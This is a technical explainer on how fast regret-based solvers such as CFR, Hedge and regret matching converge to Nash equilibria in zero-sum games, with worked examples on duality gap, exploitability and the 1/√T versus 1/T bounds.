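# Convergence rates of regret-based equilibrium solvers: 1/√T, 1/T and measured performance

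## What does a regret-based solver compute, and how is its error measured?

Regret-based equilibrium solvers compute approximate Nash equilibria, mainly for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Two learning algorithms play the game against each other for many rounds, and the solver usually returns each one's average strategy over those rounds. The approach spread through computer poker after 2007, when counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which runs a separate learner at every decision point, made it practical to solve much larger games. In 2015, a variant of CFR called CFR+ produced a near-exact solution of heads-up limit Texas hold'em, the smallest form of poker that people play competitively.

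Theorists compare these solvers by how quickly the error shrinks with the number of rounds, T. Standard methods guarantee an error of order 1/√T. Methods that guarantee an error of order 1/T have existed since the early 2000s, but the solvers that performed best in practice had only the 1/√T guarantee, according to *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2026).

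### Matrix games and equilibrium

In a zero-sum matrix game the row player picks a row of a matrix A, the column player picks a column at the same moment, and the column player pays the row player the entry where they cross. Rock-paper-scissors has this matrix:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

An observant opponent can exploit a player who always picks the same row, so players randomize. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the rows or the columns. If x is the row player's distribution and y is the column player's, the row player's expected payoff is xᵀAy, where ᵀ denotes the transpose. The row player tries to maximize this payoff and the column player tries to minimize it. Notation varies, so formulas from different papers often need a change of sign or letter before they agree.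 *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) uses y for the maximizing row player, and other authors let x minimize.

The vector Ay lists each row's expected payoff against a fixed y. A best response to y is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against it. A mixed strategy earns a weighted average of the row payoffs, so the best-response payoff is the largest entry of Ay. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one, in which both players choose each action with probability 1/3.

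John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game has a value v, with

max over x of min over y of xᵀAy = v = min over y of max over x of xᵀAy.

The row player can therefore announce an equilibrium distribution in advance, though not the actual draw, and still expect at least v. The column player can likewise keep the row player's expected payoff to at most v. These guarantees make equilibrium a sensible target in a zero-sum game, even against an opponent who plays badly. In rock-paper-scissors the value is 0. Von Stengel derives the theorem from linear programming, the maximization of a linear quantity under linear constraints. The row player looks for the largest number u such that some distribution x has an expected payoff of at least u against every column. For a small matrix, standard software solves that problem exactly, so a learning algorithm is unnecessary.

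### Duality gap and exploitability

An approximate solution needs a measure of how far it falls short. The duality gap of a pair (x, y) is

gap(x, y) = max over p of pᵀAy − min over q of xᵀAq,

where p and q range over the row and column player's strategies. The left-hand term is what the row player could earn by best-responding to y, and the right-hand term is what x earns against its worst opponent. Adding and subtracting xᵀAy splits the difference into two gains, one for each player who switches to a best response. Neither can be negative, and both are zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

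Suppose the row player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, while the column player mixes evenly. The row player cannot gain by switching, since every row earns 0 against an even mixture. The column player could win 1/4 per round on average by switching to paper, so the gap is 1/4.

Exploitability is the average of the two players' possible gains, which is half the gap, or 1/8 here. *OpenSpiel* (2019), the paper that introduced Google DeepMind's software library of games, uses this convention and calls the full gap NashConv. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) also averages over the players. But *Easy as ABCs* (2024) uses "exploitability" for the full sum, so its figures need to be halved before they are compared with the others. Definitions of "ε-equilibrium" can differ by the same factor. OpenSpiel's definition lets each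 player gain up to ε, whereas *Sparsified Linear Programming for Zero-Sum Equilibrium Finding* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) requires the sum of the two gains to stay within ε. A factor of two doesn't change a convergence rate, but it can easily reverse a close comparison between two solvers.

Poker researchers state exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g), where the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), a reproduction study, had to convert published results for its comparisons because some papers report exploitability and others NashConv, sometimes in mbb/g. The 2015 hold'em solution reached an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g, below its target of 1. That target is based on an imagined perfect opponent who plays 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for seventy years. Over those roughly 61 million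 hands, luck alone shifts the total by about as much as an edge of 1 mbb/g would, so the opponent could not show with 95% confidence that the strategy was beatable.

The two terms of the formula always bracket the value of the game, v. In the hold'em solution, the dealer's expected winnings lie between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g, an interval about 2 mbb/g wide, or twice the exploitability.

### Self-play, regret and the iterates

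In self-play, both players run a learning algorithm, and each player's strategy determines the other's payoffs. At round t the players choose strategies xₜ and yₜ. The row player then receives the payoff vector Ayₜ, with one entry per row, and the column player receives −Aᵀxₜ, with one entry per column. Each vector lists what every action available to that player would have earned in the round. The player's algorithm uses it to update the strategy for round t + 1 and doesn't need access to the matrix A.

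Regret compares the learner's record with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. For the row player,

Regret(T) = max over p of Σₜ pᵀAyₜ − Σₜ xₜᵀAyₜ.

If the opponent plays rock, rock and paper in three rounds of rock-paper-scissors while the learner always plays rock, the learner scores 0, 0 and −1. Always playing paper would have scored 1, 1 and 0, so the learner's regret is 2 − (−1) = 3. A learner that changes strategy at the right moments can outscore every fixed choice and so have negative regret. A solver's total regret must grow more slowly than T, so that the regret per round goes to zero, and with it the duality gap of the average strategies.

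Self-play produces a sequence of strategy pairs, and there are several ways to choose an answer from it. The average iterate is the mean of the strategies played, the last iterate is the most recent pair, and the best iterate is the pair with the smallest gap. Their gaps can be very different. Suppose both players cycle in step through rock, paper and scissors. In every round, either player could have won 1 by switching, so every pair, including the last and best iterates, has a gap of 2, the largest possible in this game. But after every third round, each player's average is the even mixture, so the average iterate has a gap of zero.

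Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence*, add the random iterate, a strategy pair drawn uniformly from the rounds played. A bound on the last iterate at every T is the strongest of these guarantees for strategies actually played, and a bound on the best iterate is the weakest. Storing an average takes memory, so the 2015 hold'em computation used the current strategies of CFR+ instead, which its creators had observed also approached equilibrium.

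### Games of hidden information

Poker can be represented as a game tree. Each node is a position, defined by all the cards dealt and bets made so far. A player or chance acts at every node except the leaves, which give the payoffs. Many positions look the same to the player to move, who cannot see the opponent's cards. A group of such indistinguishable positions is called an information set, and a strategy must give each action the same probability at every position in the set.

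Simultaneous choice is a special case of sequential play with hidden moves. The OpenSpiel paper recasts rock-paper-scissors by having one player write down an action and turn it face down before the other player chooses. The second player could then be in any of three positions, which form a single information set.

The theory usually assumes perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did. All positions in an information set must then share the same history of that player's own earlier information sets and actions. Under this assumption, one can describe a strategy by giving each sequence of the player's own actions a weight equal to the product of the probabilities the player assigns to those actions. The expected payoff is again xᵀAy, with a row or column of A for each sequence. The definitions of gap and regret carry over unchanged, except that x and y range over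 different sets.

In this representation, called the sequence form, the number of sequences grows only in proportion to the number of information sets and the actions available at each. The number of deterministic strategies grows much faster. Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game with six cards, has 288 information sets but more than 10⁸⁶ deterministic strategies, too many to write out as an ordinary matrix game.

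Zhang and Sandholm identify memory as the main difficulty in using exact linear programming on large games. A linear-programming solver needs the matrix A written out, and A can have as many nonzero entries as the tree has leaves. A regret-based solver can recompute payoffs from the rules and store only a few numbers per sequence, which can reduce memory use quadratically. Heads-up limit hold'em has about 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets, and even with equivalent hands merged, the regrets and strategy weights alone would have filled 262 terabytes without compression. Storing every payoff as well would take far more.

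Linear programming is still used, though. Zhang and Sandholm factored A into much sparser matrices, which made standard solvers competitive with poker-specific versions of CFR on the endgames they tested, often outperforming them when the target was high accuracy. *Fast Payoff Matrix Sparsification Techniques for Structured Extensive-Form Games* (2021) calls most off-the-shelf linear-programming methods unviable for large games, but notes that only linear or integer programming gives suitable guarantees for some tasks, such as finding strategies that use few actions or little randomness.

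### What a rate counts

A rate of 1/√T means that the gap after T iterations is at most C/√T for some constant C. Reducing this bound to a target ε takes (C/ε)² iterations, compared with C/ε at a rate of 1/T. Making ε ten times smaller therefore takes 100 times as many iterations at 1/√T and 10 times as many at 1/T. On a log-log plot, the two bounds are straight lines with slopes of −1/2 and −1.

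The hold'em computation ran for 1,579 iterations over 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 machines. If its error had shrunk exactly like 1/√T from there, reducing it tenfold would have taken almost 19 years on the same cluster, compared with less than two years at 1/T.

The constant can matter as much as the exponent. A method with the bound 1/√T has a better guarantee than one with the bound 100/T until iteration 10,000, and many practical runs stop earlier than that. Constants usually depend on the range of the payoffs and the number of actions, and some also depend on finer features of the game. Cai and colleagues call a rate uniform if one constant serves all games of a given size, and universal if it holds for every game but with a constant that may be arbitrarily large. The 1/T result that Zhang and colleagues prove for sequential games has a constant that grows as the least likely information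 set in equilibrium play becomes rarer, and in a large poker game some information sets are very rare. All these bounds describe the worst case, so a solver may converge much faster on a particular game.

Finally, T counts iterations, but some iterations take more computation than others. A fairer unit is the payoff evaluation, which is one multiplication of a strategy by A or its transpose. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, ordinary methods use two evaluations per iteration, one for each player, while an extra-gradient method, which takes a trial step before the real one, uses four. Even this unit depends on the implementation. Their count is the same whether the players update together or in turn, but in *GPU-CFR*, where the program sweeps the whole game tree, Li and Huang (2026) put an iteration with turn-taking at about twice the work. Linear programming is an extreme case of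 this trade-off, since its standard algorithms need a number of iterations that grows only like log(1/ε), but each iteration takes far more computation.

Clock time also depends on hardware and programming. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, rewrote CFR as matrix operations for a graphics processor and ran it up to 3,413 times faster than OpenSpiel's C++ version. That baseline is slow because OpenSpiel's code is written to be readable, and Li and Huang report that an optimized solver on an ordinary processor took less time per iteration than the graphics-processor version. Their own program ran 30 to 80 times faster than Kim and Sandholm's on the same graphics processor. The update rule is unchanged, so the program reaches the same error after the same number of iterations, but in less time. In a fixed time, an 80-fold speed-up allows 80 times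 the iterations, which shrinks a 1/T bound by a factor of 80 and a 1/√T bound by a factor of about 9.

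## How does a bound on regret become a bound on exploitability?

When two learners play a zero-sum game against each other for T rounds, the duality gap of their average strategies equals the sum of their regrets divided by T. Let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of the strategies xₜ and yₜ, and let R₁ and R₂ be the row and column players' regrets after T rounds. Then

gap(x̄, ȳ) = (R₁ + R₂)/T,

and exploitability, which is half the gap, is (R₁ + R₂)/(2T). The 1/√T and 1/T guarantees for average strategies both come from putting a bound on regret into this formula.

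### The proof

Write S = Σₜ xₜᵀAyₜ for the total payoff that the row player actually collects. By definition,

R₁ = max over p of Σₜ pᵀAyₜ − S.

The comparison strategy p is the same in every round, so Σₜ pᵀAyₜ equals pᵀA(Σₜ yₜ), which is T · pᵀAȳ. Therefore

R₁ = T · max over p of pᵀAȳ − S.

The best fixed strategy in hindsight is thus a best response to the opponent's average strategy.

The column player collects −S, because the game is zero-sum. A fixed strategy q would have collected −Σₜ xₜᵀAq = −T · x̄ᵀAq, and the best q makes x̄ᵀAq as small as possible. Therefore

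R₂ = S − T · min over q of x̄ᵀAq.

When the two lines are added, S cancels:

R₁ + R₂ = T · (max over p of pᵀAȳ − min over q of x̄ᵀAq) = T · gap(x̄, ȳ).

The cancellation is the only step that uses the zero-sum property. If the column player's payoffs came from a separate matrix B, the sum would contain the extra term −Σₜ xₜᵀ(A + B)yₜ, which is generally not zero. Low regret then leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker condition on the players' joint play.

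The algebra works for any two sequences of strategies, whether or not a learning algorithm produced them, but both regrets must be computed on the same pairs (xₜ, yₜ). Under alternating updates, the two learners' regrets are computed on different pairs, so S may not cancel. If the average gives later rounds more weight, the regrets must use the same weights.

Zhang and colleagues, like many others, credit the connection to Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire's *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999). *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) gives an earlier version of the argument with only one learner. The opponent sees the learner's mixed strategy in each round and best-responds to it. No fixed strategy can outscore a best response in any round, so the opponent's regret is never positive, and the gap of the average strategies is at most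 the learner's regret divided by T.

That was enough for a new proof of von Neumann's theorem. The gap of any pair of strategies is at least the difference between min max and max min, the two sides of the theorem. If some algorithm's regret per round goes to zero against every opponent, that difference must be zero.

Farina, Kroer and Sandholm call the version with two learners a "folk lemma" in *Optimistic Regret Minimization for Extensive-Form Games via Dilated Distance-Generating Functions*, and state it as an inequality, with the gap at most (R₁ + R₂)/T. (They also use "exploitability" for the whole gap, which is twice the quantity meant here.) The inequality is enough for an upper bound, but the equality also rules out averages that converge faster than the regrets imply. If the sum of regrets grows like √T in some game, the gap of the averages in that game shrinks like 1/√T, and a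 better analysis can't improve that rate.

### A worked example

In matching pennies, each player shows heads (H) or tails (T). The row player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, so A has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Suppose the row player shows H, H, T, H over four rounds and the column player shows H, T, T, T.

| Round | Row shows | Column shows | Row's payoff | Row's payoff from always T | Column's payoff from always T |
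|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | H | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | H | T | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | T | T | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | H | T | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **0** | **2** | **2** |

Both players break even. Either would have earned 2 by always showing tails and lost 2 by always showing heads, so each has a regret of 2. The identity then gives a gap of (2 + 2)/4 = 1.

Calculating from best responses gives the same answer. The average strategies are x̄ = (3/4, 1/4) and ȳ = (1/4, 3/4). Against ȳ, the row player earns 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2 with heads and 1/2 with tails, so a best response earns 1/2. Against x̄, the column player's best response is tails, which holds the row player to 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2. The gap is 1/2 − (−1/2) = 1, and the exploitability is 1/2.

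The identity holds for the sum over both players, but not for each player separately. Each player's regret per round is 1/2, but when the players use x̄ and ȳ, the row player's expected payoff is −1/4, compared with an average of 0 over the rounds played. The row player can therefore gain 3/4 by switching to a best response, and the column player only 1/4. The two gains still add up to 1, the same as the two regrets.

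*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues), which introduced CFR, therefore has a factor of two in its version of the theorem. If both players' regrets per round are below ε, their average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain more than 2ε by switching. One player may have nearly all of the combined gain, but the exploitability is still below ε.

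### Only the sum matters

The gap is never negative, so the sum of the two players' regrets isn't either. One player's regret can still be negative if the other's is large enough to offset it. Suppose both players in matching pennies show heads and then tails. The row player wins twice, while any fixed choice would have broken even, so the row player's regret is −2 and the column player's is 2. The regrets sum to zero, and both players' average strategies are (1/2, 1/2), the equilibrium.

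Zhang and colleagues plot a run of the solver PRM+ on a game with three actions per player in which one player's regret becomes negative. That player's strategies become unstable, which makes the opponent's next payoffs harder to predict. They regard this instability as the problem in their example, not negative regret in itself.

Averaging by itself doesn't produce an equilibrium. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, demonstrates this with a game in which each player chooses a or b:

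| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1 | −2 |
| **b** | −2 | 4 |

In equilibrium, both players choose a with probability 2/3. If the row player best-responds to the column player's last action, and the column player best-responds to the row player's new one, play that starts from (a, b) alternates between (a, b) and (b, a) forever. After every second round, both players' average strategies are (1/2, 1/2).

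The regrets measure how bad those averages are. The row player loses 2 every round but would have won 1 per round on average by always choosing b, so that player's regret grows by 3 per round. The column player wins 2 every round, but the best fixed action would have won only 1/2 on average, so that player's regret falls by 1.5 per round. The two regrets together grow by 1.5 per round, so the gap of the averages stays at 1.5 however long they play.

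The rate of convergence depends on how fast the sum of the two players' regrets grows. If each player's regret is at most C√T, the gap is at most 2C/√T. If the sum never exceeds a constant K, the gap is at most K/T. A proof of the 1/T rate can bound the sum directly, letting one player's negative regret offset the other's positive regret.

### Strategies that cycle, and opponents outside self-play

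Low regret for both players implies nothing about the strategies played in any particular round. Suppose that in matching pennies the loser of each round switches sides and the winner does not. Starting with two heads, play runs HH, HT, TT, TH and then repeats. After four rounds both players have broken even, and each would also have broken even by always playing heads or always playing tails. So both regrets are zero, and both average strategies are exactly the equilibrium. But in every round the loser could have gained 2 by showing the other side, so the last iterate always has a gap of 2, as in the rock-paper-scissors cycle.

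Guarantees for the strategies actually played require a stricter measure. *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) uses the cumulative duality gap, which adds up the gaps of all the pairs played. It equals the sum of the players' dynamic regrets, which compare each round's payoff with the best response in that round instead of with one fixed strategy. Because the gap is convex, the gap of the average strategies is at most the average of the gaps, so dividing a bound on the cumulative gap by the number of rounds also bounds the gap of the average strategies. The converse fails in the coin cycle, where the cumulative gap grows by 2 every round while the ordinary regrets return to zero every fourth round.

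An average strategy from self-play also has a guarantee against other opponents. The value of the game, v, lies between the two terms of the gap, so neither term can be further from v than the whole gap. In a matrix game, x̄ therefore earns at least v − (R₁ + R₂)/T per round in expectation, whatever the opponent does. *Optimistic Online Learning in Symmetric Cone Games* (2025) proves this separate bound for each player in a broader class of games.

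Against a weak opponent, the strategy may earn no more than that floor. In rock-paper-scissors, the even mixture averages 0 against someone who always plays rock, although paper would win every time. Freund and Schapire's algorithm does better because it keeps updating during the match. Its average loss is close to that of the best fixed strategy against the actual opponent, so against constant rock it eventually plays paper almost all the time. An average strategy that stays fixed during the match has no such guarantee.

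### Averaging in sequential games

The proof requires the payoff to be linear in each player's strategy, so that a sum over rounds becomes a payoff against the average strategy. It also requires an average of strategies to be a valid strategy. Sequence-form strategies have both properties (Farina, 2023, *Learning in Extensive-Form Games (Part II) And Equilibrium Perfection*), so the identity also holds for games such as poker, provided that x̄ and ȳ are averages of the sequence weights.

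Averaging the probabilities at each decision is a different operation. The lecture notes *Extensive Form Games* explain that the probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along the path, so the payoff is not linear in a player's probabilities if that player acts more than once along it.

The error can be shown in a game with two decisions. A player can take 1 from the opponent at once, or wait and then open one of two boxes. The left box wins 1 and the right box wins nothing. The opponent makes no decisions. In round 1 the player waits and opens the left box. In round 2 the player takes the 1 immediately, using a strategy under which they would have opened the right box if they had waited.

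| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Naive average | Reach-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of waiting | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability of left box after waiting | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Expected payoff | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |

The player earned the maximum in both rounds, so both players' regrets are zero, and the correct average must have a gap of zero. The naive average has a gap of 1/4 because it gives the round-2 choice of box as much weight as the round-1 choice, although the round-2 strategy never reached the boxes. The error would be much larger if the right box had a payoff of −9. A player using the naive average would then lose 1.5 per game on average, and both regrets would still be zero.

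The correct average weights each round's choice by the probability that the player's own actions lead to that decision. For an action a at an information set I, Zinkevich and colleagues define the average probability as

Σₜ rₜ(I) · σₜ(I, a) / Σₜ rₜ(I),

where σₜ(I, a) is the probability of choosing a at I in round t, and rₜ(I) is the product of the probabilities that the player's strategy in round t gives to the player's own earlier actions on the way to I. The moves of chance and the opponent do not enter into rₜ(I). For the boxes, the formula gives (1 · 1 + 0 · 0)/(1 + 0) = 1. A solver can keep a running total of the numerator for each action and divide only at the end.

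A more intuitive way to understand these weights is to suppose that the player draws one of the T rounds at random before the game and follows that round's strategy to the end. Against any opponent, the player's expected payoff is then the average of the payoffs of those strategies. If the player has reached the boxes, the draw must have been round 1, so the player is certain to choose the left box. Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, prove that when players have perfect recall, reach-weighted mixing gives every position in the game the same probability as such a draw.

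The same reasoning makes it possible to learn the average strategy from samples. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, Heinrich and Silver (2016) trained a neural network on records of a player's past games to imitate the strategies the player used in them. A strategy contributes records only for decisions it reaches, so the data are already weighted by reach.

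## Why do standard methods guarantee only 1/√T?

Standard methods guarantee a gap of order 1/√T because their regret bounds grow like √T. No algorithm can guarantee slower regret growth against an arbitrary opponent.

Let uₜ be the payoff vector a learner receives in round t (Ayₜ for the row player), and let Uₜ = u₁ + … + uₜ be the running total. Suppose the learner has n actions and all payoffs lie between −1 and 1.

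### Follow the regularized leader and mirror descent

The simplest learner plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. When both players do this, the method is called fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. An adversary can exploit this learner. Suppose two actions give payoffs of (1/2, 0) in round 1, and the payoffs then alternate between (0, 1) and (1, 0). From round 2 onward, the action leading at the start of each round yields 0 in that round, so the learner earns nothing more. Playing either action in every round would earn about T/2, so regret grows in proportion to T.

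Follow the regularized leader (FTRL) prevents these jumps by subtracting a penalty:

xₜ₊₁ = the x that maximizes η Uₜ·x − ψ(x).

Here ψ, the regularizer, is a convex function that is smallest at the even mixture, and the step size η > 0 determines how strongly the learner responds to payoffs. Online mirror descent (OMD) uses only the latest payoffs and penalizes distance from the current strategy:

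xₜ₊₁ = the x that maximizes η uₜ·x − D(x, xₜ).

The regularizer ψ also defines the distance D(x, y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ∇ψ(y)·(x − y), which is how far ψ lies above its tangent at y when both are evaluated at x.

With the entropy regularizer, ψ(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ ln xᵢ, both rules produce the same algorithm if they start from the even mixture. It is called Hedge, or multiplicative weights:

xₜ₊₁(i) = xₜ(i) e^(η uₜ(i)) / Σⱼ xₜ(j) e^(η uₜ(j)).

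With ψ(x) = ½ Σᵢ xᵢ², OMD becomes projected gradient ascent, which adds ηuₜ to the current strategy and moves to the nearest probability distribution. FTRL projects the running total ηUₜ instead, and the two can behave very differently. Suppose η = 1/2 and there are two actions. The first pays 1 and the second pays 0 for ten rounds, and then the payoffs swap. By the time of the swap, both learners always play the first action. Projected gradient ascent lowers that action's probability to 3/4 after one round of the new payoffs. FTRL takes nine rounds to reach 3/4 because the first action's lead in the running total has to shrink before its probability falls that far.

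### Hedge's bound and the trade-off behind it

Give each action the weight e^(ηUₜ(i)), and let Wₜ be the sum of the weights, so that W₀ = n. Hedge plays each action in proportion to its weight, and therefore

Wₜ / Wₜ₋₁ = Σᵢ xₜ(i) e^(η uₜ(i)) ≤ e^(η xₜ·uₜ + η²/2).

The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma, applied to payoffs with a range of 2. Multiplying over all rounds and taking logarithms gives

ln W_T ≤ ln n + η Σₜ xₜ·uₜ + η²T/2.

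The sum W_T is at least as large as its largest term, so ln W_T is at least η times the total payoff of the best fixed action. Rearranging and dividing by η gives

Regret(T) ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/2.

The step size η = √(2 ln n / T) makes the two terms equal and minimizes their sum at √(2T ln n). If both players use Hedge in an n × n game, the gap of their average strategies is at most 2√(2 ln n / T). For rock-paper-scissors after 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.03. With 1,000 actions per player, the bound is only 2.5 times as large.

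The first term of the bound is the regret from learning slowly. Suppose one row has payoff 1 and the other −1, whatever the column player does. Starting from an even mixture, Hedge accumulates regret of about (ln 2)/η, almost the entire first term, before it settles on the better row. With the best step size for 10,000 rounds, that regret is about 59, half of the full bound of 118, even though the game is trivial.

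The second term arises because the learner reacts to payoffs only after they arrive. A learner that could use uₜ when choosing xₜ would have a regret of at most (ln n)/η. A larger step η reduces the first term but increases the second. If η stays fixed, the bound on the gap never falls below η, however many rounds are played. Guaranteeing a gap of ε therefore requires a step no larger than ε and on the order of (ln n)/ε² rounds, so the guaranteed gap shrinks at a rate of 1/√T.

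The best step size depends on T, which the user may not know in advance. One remedy is to restart the algorithm in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, with a step size suited to each block. Restarting makes the regret bound in Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) about 3.4 times larger, but the bound is still of order √T.

Other regularizers lead to the same trade-off with different constants. Orabona derives a regret bound of 2L√T for projected gradient ascent, where L is the largest Euclidean length of a payoff vector. If every entry can be 1 or −1, L is √n, and with 1,000 actions the bound is 17 times Hedge's. If only one entry is nonzero in each round, L is 1, and projected gradient ascent has the better bound with eight or more actions.

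### Regret matching

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced regret matching (RM) in 2000. It has no step size. The learner keeps a total R(i) for each action, which records how much more that action would have earned than the learner did, and plays actions in proportion to their positive totals. RM+, which Oskari Tammelin introduced in 2014, differs in one line:

```
R ← (0, ..., 0)
for t = 1, ..., T:
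    P ← max(R, 0)                  (entry by entry)
    if P = 0:  x ← (1/n, ..., 1/n)
    else:      x ← P / sum(P)
    play x and observe the payoff vector u
    r ← u − (x·u)                  (subtracted from every entry)
    RM:   R ← R + r
    RM+:  R ← max(R + r, 0)
```

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the opponent plays rock and then scissors. The learner starts with the even mixture, which earns 0 against rock, so r = (0, 1, −1) and the learner switches to paper. Paper loses to scissors, so the next r is (2, 0, 1). Under RM the totals are now (2, 1, 0), so the learner plays rock with probability 2/3 and never plays scissors. RM+ reset the −1 for scissors to 0 after the first round, so its totals are (2, 1, 1) and it plays scissors with probability 1/4.

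The same argument bounds the regret of both algorithms. The strategy x is orthogonal to r, because

x·r = x·u − (x·u)(x₁ + … + xₙ) = 0.

The vector P of positive totals is a multiple of x, or zero, so P·r = 0 as well. When two vectors are at right angles, the squared length of their sum is the sum of their squared lengths, and resetting negative entries to zero can only shorten the result. Each round therefore adds at most ‖r‖² to the squared length of P. Every entry of r lies between −2 and 2, so ‖r‖² is at most 4n, and after T rounds

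‖P‖² ≤ 4nT.

The regret is at most the largest entry of P, so it is at most 2√(nT). (Under RM+, the totals can exceed an action's regret but never be less than it.) The square root appears because the distance from the origin after T steps grows only like √T when each step is at right angles to the current position.

RM and RM+ are closely related to FTRL and OMD. *Regret Matching+* (Farina, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2023) explains that RM+ is projected gradient descent on the vector of totals, with the reset as the projection. Orabona derives RM from FTRL in a similar way. In both cases, a step size would only multiply all the totals by a constant, which cancels when the learner divides by their sum, so the bound for the best step size holds without tuning. Orabona calls RM+ one of the best-performing algorithms in practice, although with 1,000 actions the bounds for RM+ and projected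 gradient ascent are both 17 times larger than Hedge's.

### What an adversary can force

Suppose an adversary ignores the learner and flips a fair coin for each action in every round, giving it a payoff of 1 for heads and −1 for tails. Past flips contain no information about the next one, so every learner has an expected payoff of 0. But some action will do better than that by luck. With two actions that always receive opposite payoffs, the better one finishes with an expected total of about √(2T/π), or 0.8√T, which is also the learner's expected regret. *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (2022) proves that an algorithm by Thomas Cover keeps regret within a constant of this figure.

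With n independent actions, the expected total of the best one approaches √(2T ln n) when n and T are both large. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives half this value because its losses lie between 0 and 1. The lower bound equals Hedge's upper bound, including the constant, a match the textbook calls "an extremely rare case". *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret* (2015) extends the argument to finite n and T.

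A learner whose expected regret over random coin sequences is √(2T ln n) must have at least that much regret on some particular sequence, so no algorithm can guarantee less on all sequences. Orabona points out that this limit doesn't prevent an algorithm from having much lower regret on easier sequences while keeping the worst-case bound.

### Is self-play really that slow?

Standard methods in self-play have a gap of at most order 1/√T, but this upper bound doesn't prove that the gap shrinks that slowly. If two Hedge players start rock-paper-scissors from the even mixture, every action earns 0 in every round, so their strategies never change and the gap is always zero. The coin-flip argument shows that an adversary can force regret of order √T, but it doesn't prove that self-play is slow either, because the payoffs in self-play come from another learner. Researchers sometimes conflate these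 two bounds with the actual rate in self-play.

Proving slow convergence requires a specific game and starting point. For Hedge, *Hedging in games* (Chen and Peng, 2020) shows that for every fixed step size, there is a two-action game in which at least one player has regret of order √T at some point between rounds T and T + √T. This holds even if the players choose the step size knowing T. The proof uses different games for different step sizes, and uses a zero-sum game, matching pennies, only for step sizes from roughly a constant times 1/√T up to 3.

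In that game the strategies spiral away from equilibrium. After T rounds, at least one player almost always shows the same side and takes on the order of √T rounds to change. The opponent adapts, and for much of that time one player wins nearly every round. This shifts the total winnings by order √T, and whichever player is behind has at least that much regret.

The gap depends on the sum of the two regrets, and the theorem bounds only the larger one, but the spiral also implies that the gap shrinks slowly. In matching pennies, Hedge changes a player's log-odds of heads in each round by 2η times the difference between the opponent's probabilities of heads and tails. Chen and Peng prove that some player's log-odds reach order η√T. The opponent's differences must then add up to order √T, so the opponent's average strategy is still about 1/√T away from the even mixture. For smaller steps, including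 the one that minimizes Hedge's bound, the trivial game with one better row is enough to show that the gap shrinks slowly. The row player's regret of (ln 2)/η is then at least of order √T, and the column player's regret is zero, so it does not offset the row player's.

Gradient methods are also slow in matching pennies. Bailey and Piliouras proved in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) that when players update simultaneously with a fixed step size, regret grows exactly like √T. The general bound for a fixed step size is worse, growing in proportion to T. If the players instead take turns updating and their strategies can be any vectors, regret stays bounded, according to *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019).

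Fictitious play, which is FTRL without a regularizer, can be much slower. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that it converges in every zero-sum game, but her proof gives a rate of only t^(−1/18) for a 10 × 10 game. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured a rate of t^(−1/2) for all games. Daskalakis and Pan refuted this in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), with a rate of t^(−1/n) on the n × n identity matrix, but their construction relied on an adversary to break ties between best responses. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019) proved a rate of t^(−1/2) for a class of games that includes the identity matrix, when a fixed rule breaks ties.

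Ties are not the only obstacle. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, constructed a 10 × 10 game with no ties after the first round in which fictitious play converges at a rate of t^(−1/3). Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, proved that for every whole number k ≥ 2 there is a game with a rate of exactly t^(−1/k), and checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean. One such game, with 76 actions per player, has a rate of t^(−1/8), so halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds.

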